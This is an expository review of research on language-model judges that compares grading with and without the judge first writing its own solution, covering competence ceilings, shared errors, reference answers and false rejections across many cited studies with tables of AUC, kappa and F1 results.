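To beat both, the judge has to abandon its solution more often when the solution is wrong. Suppose it abandons 10% of its right solutions and 50% of its wrong ones, matching is again perfect, and its holistic verdicts are equally accurate in both cases. It then accepts 82.8% of correct answers and 23.5% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.80. The assumption about holistic verdicts is generous, since a question the judge fails to solve is probably also harder to judge holistically. But the calculation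 suggests that a judge can gain a good deal from abandoning solutions if it is much more likely to abandon wrong ones, and nothing if it abandons them indiscriminately.

### Tests on real judges

To test the formula, Chen and colleagues took answers from SkillOpt, a program that repeatedly rewrites a set of instructions for a fixed language model, here Claude Haiku. SkillOpt keeps a rewrite only if it improves the model's score against known answers. The judge scored 210 answers to research-mathematics questions, 360 to factual questions and 198 to questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its scores did not affect which rewrites SkillOpt kept, though they did in a separate experiment. An early version showed the judge only the letter of the chosen option, without its text, so no judge could have beaten chance, and the resulting AUC of about 0.5 did not measure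 competence.

Easy questions can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose nine of ten answers to an easy question are correct, but only one of ten answers to a hard question is. Without reading any of the answers, a judge could give a 1 to every answer to the easy question and a 0 to every answer to the hard one. It would then give a 1 to 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.90.

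Chen and colleagues correct for this by comparing correct and wrong answers only within the same question. Every comparison is then a tie for the imaginary judge, so its AUC drops to 0.5. For Claude Sonnet, the main judge in the tests, the correction lowered AUC on factual questions from 0.855 to 0.735. On mathematics it made little difference (0.457 before, 0.489 after). GPQA-Diamond had only one answer per question, so no correction was possible.

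The next table compares the observed AUC with the ceiling from the formula. Competence here is the share of questions that the judge answered correctly without seeing a candidate.

| Questions | Judge | Competence | Ceiling | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual, free text | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual, free text | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
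| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (uncorrected) |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (uncorrected) |

Four of the five results are below the ceiling. This test is lenient, because a judge can fall below the ceiling for many reasons. On factual questions, Haiku solved more than Sonnet but graded noticeably worse. Haiku was grading its own answers, so shared errors are an obvious possible cause. If shared errors explained the whole shortfall, ρ would be 1 + 0.633 − 2 × 0.634, or about 0.37, compared with about 0.10 for Sonnet. Noise in the scores could also explain part of the shortfall.

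Haiku's result on GPQA-Diamond exceeds the ceiling by 0.10. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations: the uncorrected AUC may be too high because of easy questions, and Haiku's competence while grading may be higher than its score when solving alone. They say a competence of 0.66 would remove the violation, but their formula gives a ceiling of 0.773 at that level, and reaching 0.794 takes a competence of about 0.69. That is still plausible, since Haiku got 141 of 198 questions right, or 71%, when it answered the same benchmark under SkillOpt's instructions.

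A similar discrepancy weakens the result on mathematics, which Chen and colleagues consider their clearest case of a judge grading at chance level because it lacks competence. Sonnet solved only 26.7% of these problems alone, against 20% for guessing. Yet Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, produced the candidate answers, and 87 of the 210 (41%) were correct. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the conditions differed, but Sonnet may have been more capable than its score suggests. If so, something other than low competence limited its grading.

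Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements with four judges from other developers. Each cell gives the judge's AUC, with its competence in brackets:

| Questions | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen-7B | MiMo-7B | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45 (14%) | 0.32 (21%) | 0.57 (11%) | 0.31 (8%) |
| Factual | 0.75 (35%) | 0.77 (33%) | 0.67 (42%) | 0.80 (80%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.48 (37%) | 0.55 (26%) | 0.47 (42%) | 0.76 (73%) |

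The broad pattern holds, since all four judges do poorly on mathematics and better on factual questions, and DeepSeek-V4-flash shows the contrast within a single judge. The details fit less well, since four of the twelve AUCs exceed the ceilings that the formula gives from the competence figures. These AUCs lack the within-question correction. Two of the four are on factual questions, where a correction as large as Sonnet's would bring them under their ceilings.

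Some of the AUCs on mathematics are also too low to be explained by a lack of signal. An AUC of 0.31 is as far from chance as 0.69, though Chen and colleagues call the whole range from 0.31 to 0.57 near random. With five options and evenly spread errors, a judge that never solved a problem correctly would have an AUC of 0.375. Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-V4-flash fell below that, so something besides failing to solve the problems must have led them to favour wrong answers. Either shared errors or a preference for well-presented wrong answers would explain this.

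Results from a newer and larger test fit the general picture for small judges. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had judges grade 4,530 answers to 755 numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Without the answer key, open-weight judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters couldn't reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones.

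### Why published accuracy overstates competence

A developer checking whether a judge clears the threshold will probably look up its benchmark score. For Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond, Chen and colleagues got 0.840 when they counted only the questions it finished, and 0.626 when they counted unfinished ones as failures. The two figures imply that Sonnet ran out of its token allowance on about a quarter of the questions. These tend to be the hard ones, so leaving them out inflates the judge's score. DeepSeek-V4-flash's score fell from 94.8% to 73.0% with the same change in counting.

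The predicted maximum AUC would be 0.89 with a competence of 0.840, but it is 0.75 with a competence of 0.626, which is close to the 0.735 that Chen and colleagues observed.

Some of the remaining 0.626 may come from questions that were in Sonnet's training data. To check, Chen and colleagues tested Sonnet on hard physics, chemistry and biology questions from SuperGPQA, a newer and larger collection, and its score fell to 0.547. The 7.9-point drop is an uncertain measure of memorisation, since the new questions may be harder.

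Counting unfinished answers as failures could also be too strict, because a judge that runs out of tokens while solving a problem alone may need far fewer to assess an answer it is given.

### Solving with a candidate in view

The formula uses a single value for competence, but the judge usually solves the problem with the candidate's answer in its prompt. Chen and colleagues expect seeing the answer to help, especially with weaker judges. They can also run the formula backwards to find the competence that would produce a given AUC. The result for Haiku on GPQA-Diamond is 0.691, while Haiku working alone solved only 0.353 of the SuperGPQA questions. The gap is too wide to trust either number as an estimate of competence, and some of it must come from the different questions and the uncorrected AUC.

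Experiments show that models solve problems better when they see a right answer and worse when they see a wrong one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models solve problems with and without a wrong draft solution in the prompt. When there was a draft, the prompt told the models to check it step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then give their own solution. The problems were a fairly hard subset of each benchmark, chosen so that strong open-weight models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

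| Model | Problems | Solved alone | Solved with one wrong draft in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 58.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 | HMMT 2025 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | HMMT 2025 | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The strongest models' scores dropped little or not at all, but Cheng and colleagues tested these models only on competition mathematics, which they already did well on. Correct drafts generally raised scores. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their performance on most tasks.

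These losses probably overstate the damage to grading. GPT-OSS-20B solved far fewer problems even when it had correctly labeled the draft wrong. As a judge, it would have given the right verdict in those cases despite its poor solution.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) measured how often a solver ends up with an answer it was shown, giving Qwen3-4B four candidate solutions at a time on 60 competition problems. When all four were wrong, the model solved 15.5% of the problems, compared with 27.7% without candidates. When at least two were correct, it solved 88.7%, compared with 59.7% without candidates.

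In the all-wrong sets from AIME, one of the two competitions, 84.5% of the model's wrong answers matched one of the four candidates when it could see them. When it couldn't, it matched one of the same four 37.1% of the time, only because it tends to make those mistakes anyway. On HMMT, the other competition, the figures were 89.2% and 50.6%. Seeing the candidates therefore raised both quantities in the formula, competence where correct answers were available and the shared-error rate where none were.

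Together, the accuracies and match rates imply that the model's chance of ending on one of the displayed wrong answers rose by roughly 40 percentage points, while the gain with correct candidates was 29 points. Seeing the candidates would make a judge that behaved this way grade worse. This is only a rough guide to grading, because the model saw four candidates and had to solve the problem rather than grade one answer.

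Copying explains at most part of the loss. Farmanfarmaian found that showing the model solutions to unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, by about 16 points. The model may have worked less on the problem. It wrote an average of 1,737 tokens when shown four wrong candidates, compared with 8,310 without them.

Showing a model a single answer has a similar effect, even without any reasoning. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open-weight models a randomly chosen wrong option on GPQA-Diamond as a user's suggestion. Between 35% and 89% of the models' wrong answers repeated the suggestion, compared with about a third expected by chance. The suggestions weren't drawn from the models' own usual mistakes, so a judge may pick up errors it would never have made alone.

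If the judge sees the candidate answer before solving the problem, the formula needs two values for competence, a higher one when the candidate is correct and a lower one when it is wrong. The share of correct answers the judge accepts depends on the higher value, while the lower value leaves more room for the judge and the candidate to make the same error. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, describe the same effect as a shift towards whichever answer the solver sees, which can widen or narrow the correct answer's lead over the most popular wrong one. A benchmark score that counts unfinished answers is a fair estimate of c if the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate. If the judge sees the candidate first, the score can be too high or too low.

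### Where the agreement model does not apply

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. If a candidate states that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the judge only has to multiply, and it can grade almost perfectly even if it could never have found the factors. Chen and colleagues give other examples, such as checking the units or one step of a proof. These checks may catch many wrong answers without confirming the right ones, so the formula can understate how well a judge rejects wrong answers while still describing how well it accepts right ones.

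A written standard can also replace the judge's own solution. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gave several judges the same answers to grade and a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2%. More reasoning effort made judges more consistent when they graded an answer again but didn't change how the answers compared with one another. If the judges had relied mainly on their own solutions, stronger and weaker judges should have given different scores. But their agreement doesn't prove they were right, since an error in the rubric would mislead them all in the same way.

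For essays, designs and other open-ended work, c and k have no clear meaning, so the formula can't say how much self-anchoring costs there.

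## Solving first compared with judging without a solution

Judges that have no solution to compare with err mostly by accepting wrong answers, so solving first could help most with that error. Lin and colleagues measured this tendency in 11 judges, including Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large 2. The judges reasoned step by step, without a reference, and graded answers from Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B one at a time. For each judge, Lin and colleagues subtracted the share of answers that were correct from the share the judge accepted.

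On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, the difference ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 22 for Mistral Large 2. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it ranged from 1 to 7. The difference equals false acceptances minus false rejections per 100 answers, so Mistral Large 2 falsely accepted at least 22 of every 100 MMLU-Pro answers, and more if it rejected any correct ones.

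Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when judging wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they could answer correctly themselves.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness on mathematics problems. Each judge received two worked solutions and had to decide whether both were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was. The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. When exactly one was correct, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict on 78% of GSM8K pairs and 72% of pairs from MATH, a set of competition problems.

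The judges' accuracy also depended on which model had written the correct solution. They sometimes scored close to 100% when it was the stronger of the two models, but often below 20% when it was the weaker one. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. They could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from simple features of style, such as sequences of parts of speech. But style may also be a clue to correctness, so this doesn't prove that judges relied on style alone.

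Stephan and colleagues recommend having the judge answer the question itself, then taking the majority among its answer and those of the two candidates. This worked better than asking the judge to pick the better solution, which did not reliably improve results. If the two candidates agree, they can outvote the judge.

### Newer judges without a reference

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and also found that they tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference answer to the prompt reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a subset that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

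Judges that reason at length before answering can also accept flawed working. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) damaged 720 correct solutions to competition and exam problems in controlled ways. The judges, which had no reference, were DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the solutions when one number in the middle of the working was changed, and 93%, 98% and 90% of the undamaged ones. The judges' task was to check the reasoning, though a lenient grader might let this change pass, since a single altered number that later steps ignore is close to a typing error.

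V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected far more solutions when only the final answer was changed. They rejected fewer when the same wrong number also replaced the right one throughout the working. A judge that only compared the final answer with its own would have treated both versions alike. At least some of the rejections must therefore have come from a mismatch between the working and the answer, which a judge can detect without solving the problem. The small judge accepted most of the wrong answers.

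Claude Opus 5.5 is a partial exception. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, it graded answers about solar cells without the answer key, rejecting 30.7% of the correct ones and accepting 11.1% of the wrong ones. It was too strict by those rates, but it accepted more answers overall than were correct. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct, so it accepted roughly 400 wrong answers and rejected roughly 280 correct ones, which brought its overall acceptance rate to 23.0%.

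The questions required statistics from a body of data that Opus could not check, so working out its own answer probably wouldn't have helped much. With the key, Opus accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of correct ones. Without the key, Qwen3-8B did fit the usual pattern, accepting 58.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 22.4% of correct ones. Judges commonly accept too many wrong answers, but a developer can't assume that every judge will do so on every task.

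### A judge that can solve almost every problem

Solving first should help most when the judge is good at the task and the candidates are bad at it. Zhou tested a case close to this. Qwen3-4B answered 1,319 GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and got 21% right. The same model, which solved 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, then graded those answers.

As a holistic judge, Qwen3-4B accepted about 96% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. Zhou then had it solve each problem without seeing the candidate, and accepted the candidate only if the two final answers matched. With this method, it accepted 97% of correct answers and 1.2% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers.

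The wording of the prompt made a large difference when Zhou tested two prompts on 128 problems, using candidate answers from a version of the model trained to win the judge's approval. The first prompt told the judge to recompute the answer independently and reject if unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The second required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, with the candidate answer still visible, and the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. A Llama 3.1 8B judge improved almost as much when it had to write its answer first, with balanced accuracy rising from 0.54 to about 0.96.

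Zhou's judge wrote down the correct answer 97% of the time despite seeing the candidate. This looks better for solving and judging in the same response than the MT-Bench case, where GPT-4 copied a candidate's miscount into its own solution. Two likely reasons for the difference are that the problems were easy for Zhou's judge and that the candidates' reasoning was suppressed, which left less working to copy.

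Solving first helped less on harder tasks. For programming problems, Zhou had judges choose among 16 candidate programs, then compared how often a judge accepted its choice with how often that choice passed its tests. Qwen3-8B overstated the pass rate by 37.8 percentage points as a holistic judge and by 22.7 when it first wrote its own solution. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, solving first raised the overstatement from 58.8 to 63.7 points because most of its own solutions were wrong.

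With a single program per problem and no choosing between programs, Qwen3-8B's overstatement fell to zero. It may still have made mistakes, because overstatement is again false acceptances minus false rejections, which is zero whenever the two are equal.

### Questions the judge gets wrong

Zhou's results depend on whether the judge can solve the problem, and Krumdick and colleagues measured that dependence directly. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Of the questions, 160 were new ones about business and finance, which took financial professionals about an hour each to write and check, and 40 came from MT-Bench. Three people graded every answer and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

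Five of the six models also served as judges, so the human grades showed which questions each judge could answer correctly. GPT-4o, the best of them, answered about 70% correctly. In the pairwise test, every pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, in the original paper and in an April 2026 revision.

| GPT-4o, choosing between two answers | 2025 version | 2026 revision |
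|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered correctly, no reference | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| The same, with its own answer as the reference | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Questions it answered wrongly, no reference | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| The same, with its own answer as the reference | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In both versions, GPT-4o's own answer helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The benefit fell from 0.27 to 0.08 in the revision because the holistic judge did much better, while the harm stayed at 0.14. The revised method takes a majority vote over five runs of the judge, which may explain some of the judge's improvement.

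Krumdick and colleagues highlight a larger difference, reporting that GPT-4o's kappa with its own reference drops from 0.86 on questions it could answer to 0.16 on questions it could not (0.78 to 0.14 in the original). This drop compares two sets of questions judged the same way. Without any reference, GPT-4o scored 0.78 on the first set and 0.30 on the second, so 0.48 of the 0.70 drop was present without one. The self-written reference accounts for the remaining 0.22, since it raised kappa by 0.08 on the first set and lowered it by 0.14 on the second.

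The evidence for harm is also weaker than the evidence for help. In the original paper, all five judges had lower kappas with their own reference on questions they had answered wrongly, by 0.02 to 0.14. But the intervals overlapped for every judge, and GPT-4o's two kappas had margins of ±0.15 and ±0.17. The effect could still be real, because both methods graded the same pairs and a paired comparison would be more precise. In the revision, four judges did worse and Phi 4 stayed level.

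The revision also reports F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. GPT-4o did worse on this measure too, falling from 0.62 to 0.54 on the questions it had missed. Llama 3.3 70B fell by only 0.01, and Yi 1.5 34B and Qwen 2.5 7B improved slightly. GPT-4o is the only judge whose loss looks substantial on both measures.

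A self-written reference raised F1 for all five judges, by 0.02 to 0.08, over all pairs, including those on questions the judges had answered incorrectly. A human-written reference added a further 0.09 to 0.31. With a human-written reference, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model graded better than GPT-4o did without a reference.

Some of the human reference's advantage comes from the study's design. The human graders saw the same reference and were told to grade only against it, so a judge that followed it closely would agree with them even where the reference contained an error. At least one reference contains a small error: it gives $183,160,000 divided by $550,750,000 as 33.24%, when the result is 33.26%. The rounded answer, 33%, is unaffected.

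A reference is also of limited use without a capable judge. Krumdick and colleagues tried choosing whichever answer shared more wording with the human reference, and the best such method reached a kappa of 0.28. Every judge given a human reference did better than that, and better than every reward model they tried. Without a reference, some judges did no better than these word-matching methods.

### Grading one answer at a time

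The harm from a wrong solution mostly disappears in pointwise grading. Each cell shows two kappas from the revision, with no reference on the left and with the judge's own answer as the reference on the right.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.53 |
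| Phi 4 | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.27 → 0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.29 | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.38 → 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.24 → 0.43 |

On the questions the judges had answered wrongly, two judges improved and the others barely changed. One reason is that the holistic judges were already close to chance on those questions, so they could not get much worse. Another is that a wrong solution can help a judge grade single answers but can't help it compare pairs.

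If the judge's own solution is wrong and it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, the correct answer never matches its solution. The judge either picks the candidate that shares its mistake, as the triangle judge did, or finds no match, and its solution doesn't help it choose. When it grades answers one at a time, it still correctly rejects every wrong answer that differs from its own. On questions that the judge gets wrong, most candidates are probably wrong too, in various ways, so rejecting nearly everything produces mostly correct verdicts.

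The last column contains a puzzle. Phi 4's kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.47 over all questions, although it didn't improve on the questions it had answered correctly or on those it had answered wrongly. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers to questions it can solve, 80 of them correct, and 100 answers to questions it can't solve, 20 of them correct. On the solvable questions, it accepts 72 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones under either method. On the rest, it can't tell right from wrong at all:

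| Answers to questions it can't solve | No reference | Own reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 64 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Kappa on these questions | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa on all 200 answers | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Writing its own reference solution makes this judge more likely to reject any answer to a hard question. Its grades then agree more often with the true grades, because most answers to hard questions are wrong, but it is no better at telling a right answer from a wrong one on the same question. The change would make a benchmark's average score more accurate, but it wouldn't help pick the best of 64 answers to one problem.

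The F1 scores support the idea that the judges became stricter. Kappa over all questions rose for four of the five judges, but F1 rose for none of them, and Phi 4's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.74. A stricter judge rejects more wrong answers, which raises F1 because fewer of the accepted answers are wrong. It also rejects more correct answers, which lowers F1, so the two effects can cancel out. Kappa can still rise because it also counts correctly rejected answers as agreement.

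Krumdick and colleagues repeated the pointwise test with a second set of prompts and found similar results overall, though Yi 1.5 34B's results changed more than the other models'. Giving Yi its own answer as a reference made no difference to its kappa with the first prompts, but raised it from 0.22 to 0.40 with the second. A developer who tested only one set of prompts could have concluded either that the reference helped Yi or that it made no difference.

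### When the reference is wrong on purpose

A self-written reference is wrong mainly on questions the judge finds hard, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the bad reference from the effect of the hard question. Krumdick and colleagues avoided this problem by using deliberately wrong references for questions that GPT-4o could answer. For the same questions, they also tried random references taken from unrelated questions.

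| Reference | Kappa where the judge had answered correctly | Kappa where the judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Human-written | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Judges that could answer the question still followed the wrong reference and lost more than half of their agreement with the human graders, while judges that couldn't answer it lost none. The judges rejected very many correct answers but accepted few wrong ones. An unrelated reference did much less damage to capable judges than a plausible wrong one, so the harm comes from the content of the reference and not merely from extra text in the prompt.

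In every condition with a reference, including the self-written one, the prompt encouraged the judge to follow the reference by stating that it is "always correct". A judge given its own unchecked answer was therefore told that the answer was correct, but not who had written it. A judge that solves the problem at the start of its response gets no such instruction and may revise its answer more readily.

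GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference anyway. One altered reference swapped the definitions of annuities, which pay out a regular income, and IRAs, which are American retirement savings accounts. GPT-4o identified the inaccuracies and marked the candidate's accurate answer correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges disregarded the reference much more often. The researchers swapped the reference answers to factual questions for different ones and told judges to grade against the new ones, but the judges often failed to do so when these contradicted their own knowledge. This is a fault when the reference is trustworthy, and the researchers suggest training judges out of it. The same tendency would help a judge that had written a faulty reference itself.

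The two results probably differ because the errors were of different kinds. A judge can recognise a swapped fact or definition immediately, but it has to redo a calculation to find an altered step in the middle. A judge's own mistakes are also less likely to contradict its knowledge, because they come from it. A judge's tendency to disobey wrong references may therefore protect it less from those it wrote itself than these experiments suggest.

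### Dependence is not accuracy

Krumdick and colleagues' results show that a judge's verdicts follow its own solution, whether that solution is right or wrong. Lin and colleagues tried to strengthen that connection. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks: the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, three sets of word problems, and four sets of conversations with human preferences. In their version of solving first, they give the judge an answer it wrote earlier as the reference. They also prompt it to solve the question again and compare the new result with both the reference and the candidate answer, which gives it a chance to notice a mistake in its earlier answer.

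For every grading, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts: whether the judge had solved the question (G), whether its verdict was right (J), and whether the candidate was correct (A). G and J may be correlated only because candidates also do well on easy questions and judges tend to accept. To remove that influence, they calculated the partial correlation

r(G, J given A) = (r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)) / √((1 − r(G, A)²) × (1 − r(J, A)²))

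where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. A value of 0 means that, once the candidate's correctness is taken into account, solving the question has no linear relation to judging it well.

The partial correlation on MMLU-Pro ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 across judges without a reference, and from 0.41 to 0.59 with a self-written reference. It rose by about 0.35 on average across the three datasets that Lin and colleagues report in detail. They present self-written references as a way to align solving and judging ability, which could let a developer choose a judge by looking up how well it solves problems.

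A higher correlation between solving and judging doesn't mean better verdicts, though. Suppose a judge grades 100 correct answers and can solve half of the questions. As a holistic judge, it accepts 45 of the 50 answers to questions it can solve and 45 of the other 50. Its accuracy is 90%, and the correlation is 0. Now suppose the judge solves each question first and accepts only answers that match its own. It accepts all 50 answers to the questions it can solve and none of the others. The correlation rises to 1 because the judge is now wrong on exactly the questions it can't solve, but its accuracy falls to 50%.

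The example contains only correct answers, which is the worst case for solving first. If it also included wrong answers, solving first would help the judge reject some of them. The correlation would also be lower, because a judge with a wrong solution can still reject a wrong answer. A separate measurement is needed to tell whether solving first improves the verdicts overall.

Lin and colleagues did so on MMLU-Pro, using F1. Judges did better with a self-written reference than with ordinary reasoning when they could solve more than about 50% of the questions, and worse when they could solve fewer. They stress that the threshold will differ between datasets, as the break-even condition c − ρ > h − f also implies. It may also depend on the measure. Krumdick and colleagues' pointwise judges improved on kappa but not on F1, so a measure that, like kappa, also counts correctly rejected answers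 might give a lower threshold.

F1 also exaggerates how much better judges do on questions they can solve. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, judging without a reference, had an F1 of 89% on the questions it could solve and 33% on the rest. Suppose that 80% of candidate answers are correct on the questions a judge can solve and 10% on the others. A judge that accepted every answer would then have an F1 of 89% on the first group and 18% on the second. Lin and colleagues noticed this problem, so they used the partial correlation, which was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases without a reference.

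### Questions with many good answers

Each of these comparisons mainly concerns questions with one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested supplied references on tasks with one acceptable answer and tasks with more than one. Where only one answer was acceptable, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on 500 pairs. The researchers point out that some of this gain was easy to achieve because a correct answer in this test repeated the reference.

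The judge reached 0.852 when given relevant background knowledge instead of the reference. This achieved three quarters of the improvement without giving the judge an answer to compare against, and a developer may be able to supply such knowledge when there is no answer key.

In a test on 310 summaries, where many different summaries could be good, giving the judge a reference summary led it to flag more correct sentences as errors. The evidence is weak because the increase was just statistically significant under strict scoring (p = 0.047) and not significant under generous scoring (p = 0.133). The increase is plausible, though, because a good summary can include a point that the reference leaves out. A summary written by the judge would have the same drawback and might also contain errors.

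### The results side by side

The table lists the direct comparisons between judging with the judge's own solution and judging without one. The measures differ from row to row, so only the two figures within a row can be compared. Some of the JudgeBench gain may come from reasoning of any kind, which the prompt without a solution did not allow. The kappas and F1 scores from Krumdick and colleagues come from the 2026 revision.

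| Source and judge | Task | Measure | No solution | Own solution | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues (JudgeBench), GPT-4o | Hard pairs, one correct | Pairs judged correctly | 50.9% | 56.6% | Own solution, by 5.7 points |
| Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o | Pairs, questions it answered correctly | Kappa | 0.78 | 0.86 | Own solution, by 0.08 |
| Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o | Pairs, questions it answered wrongly | Kappa | 0.30 | 0.16 | No solution, by 0.14 |
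| Krumdick and colleagues, five judges | All pairs | F1 | 0.42 to 0.82 | 0.50 to 0.86 | Own solution, by 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Krumdick and colleagues, five judges | Single answers, all questions | Kappa | 0.24 to 0.47 | 0.37 to 0.53 | Own solution for four, by 0.05 to 0.20; Yi level |
| Lin and colleagues, 11 judges | Single answers, MMLU-Pro | F1 | Higher for weak solvers | Higher for strong solvers | Changes at about 50% solved |
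| Zhou, Qwen3-4B | Single answers, GSM8K | Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.98 | Own solution, by 0.32 |
| Zhou, Qwen3-8B | Best of 16 programs | Overstated pass rate | 37.8 points | 22.7 points | Own solution, by 15.1 points |
| Zhou, Qwen3-1.7B | Best of 16 programs | Overstated pass rate | 58.8 points | 63.7 points | No solution, by 4.9 points |

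## Correct answers marked wrong

A judge that solves the problem first can reject a correct answer because its own solution is wrong, as the triangle judge did when it calculated an area of 0 and rejected the correct answer, 3. A judge can also reject a correct answer because it looks different from the one it expects. One textbook question asks how many yards longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field, and the textbook's answer is 9.4. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five leading models graded the answer 9.361, which rounds to 9.4, and all five gave it zero.

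A judge that solves problems better should make fewer rejections like the triangle judge's. It may still reject 9.361.

### Harder problems, more rejections

Zhou and colleagues measured how often judges accept correct answers to problems of varying difficulty. They used 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o, each as both solver and judge, on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They had every model try each problem 64 times and used the average share of correct attempts to measure its difficulty. Each judge then graded eight answers per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible.

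When the problems were sorted by difficulty into four equal groups, judges accepted more correct answers in each easier group, in all three subjects. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend.

The agreement model from earlier predicts roughly this. The judge's competence, c, is lower on harder problems, so fewer correct answers match its own. Wrong answers seldom match the judge's answer on easy or hard problems if there are many possible answers. If the judge had instead become more suspicious of every answer on hard problems, it should also have rejected more wrong answers there, unless it had also become worse at spotting errors.

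The trend for correct answers also held for the much larger Qwen3-235B and for two Qwen3 judges that reasoned at length. It held again when Zhou and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B to solve each mathematics problem first and refer to its own solution while grading. They used that prompt to check that the trend was robust, and the result doesn't show whether the instruction to solve first raises or lowers false rejections overall.

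### Mistakes in the judge's own solution

The judges in the main experiment were not told to solve the problems, but their explanations often contained solutions. In one case the premises were that some mammals have teeth, platypuses have no teeth, platypuses are mammals, and humans have teeth. The question was whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles, and the options were yes, no and uncertain. The right answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a mammal that is also a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B found the candidate's reasoning mostly correct but marked its correct answer wrong, because it used facts about animals that were not in the premises to conclude that the answer should be "no".

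To find out how common such cases were, Zhou and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's gradings of correct answers. They sampled 5,000 of these gradings from each difficulty group, and GPT-4.1-mini checked them in two steps:

1. It looked for any sign that GPT-4o had worked out a solution of its own. A partial or implied solution was enough, including a remark about what actually follows from the premises.
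2. If it found one, it compared GPT-4o's reasoning with the known answer and looked for mistakes. Its instructions were to ignore the verdict.

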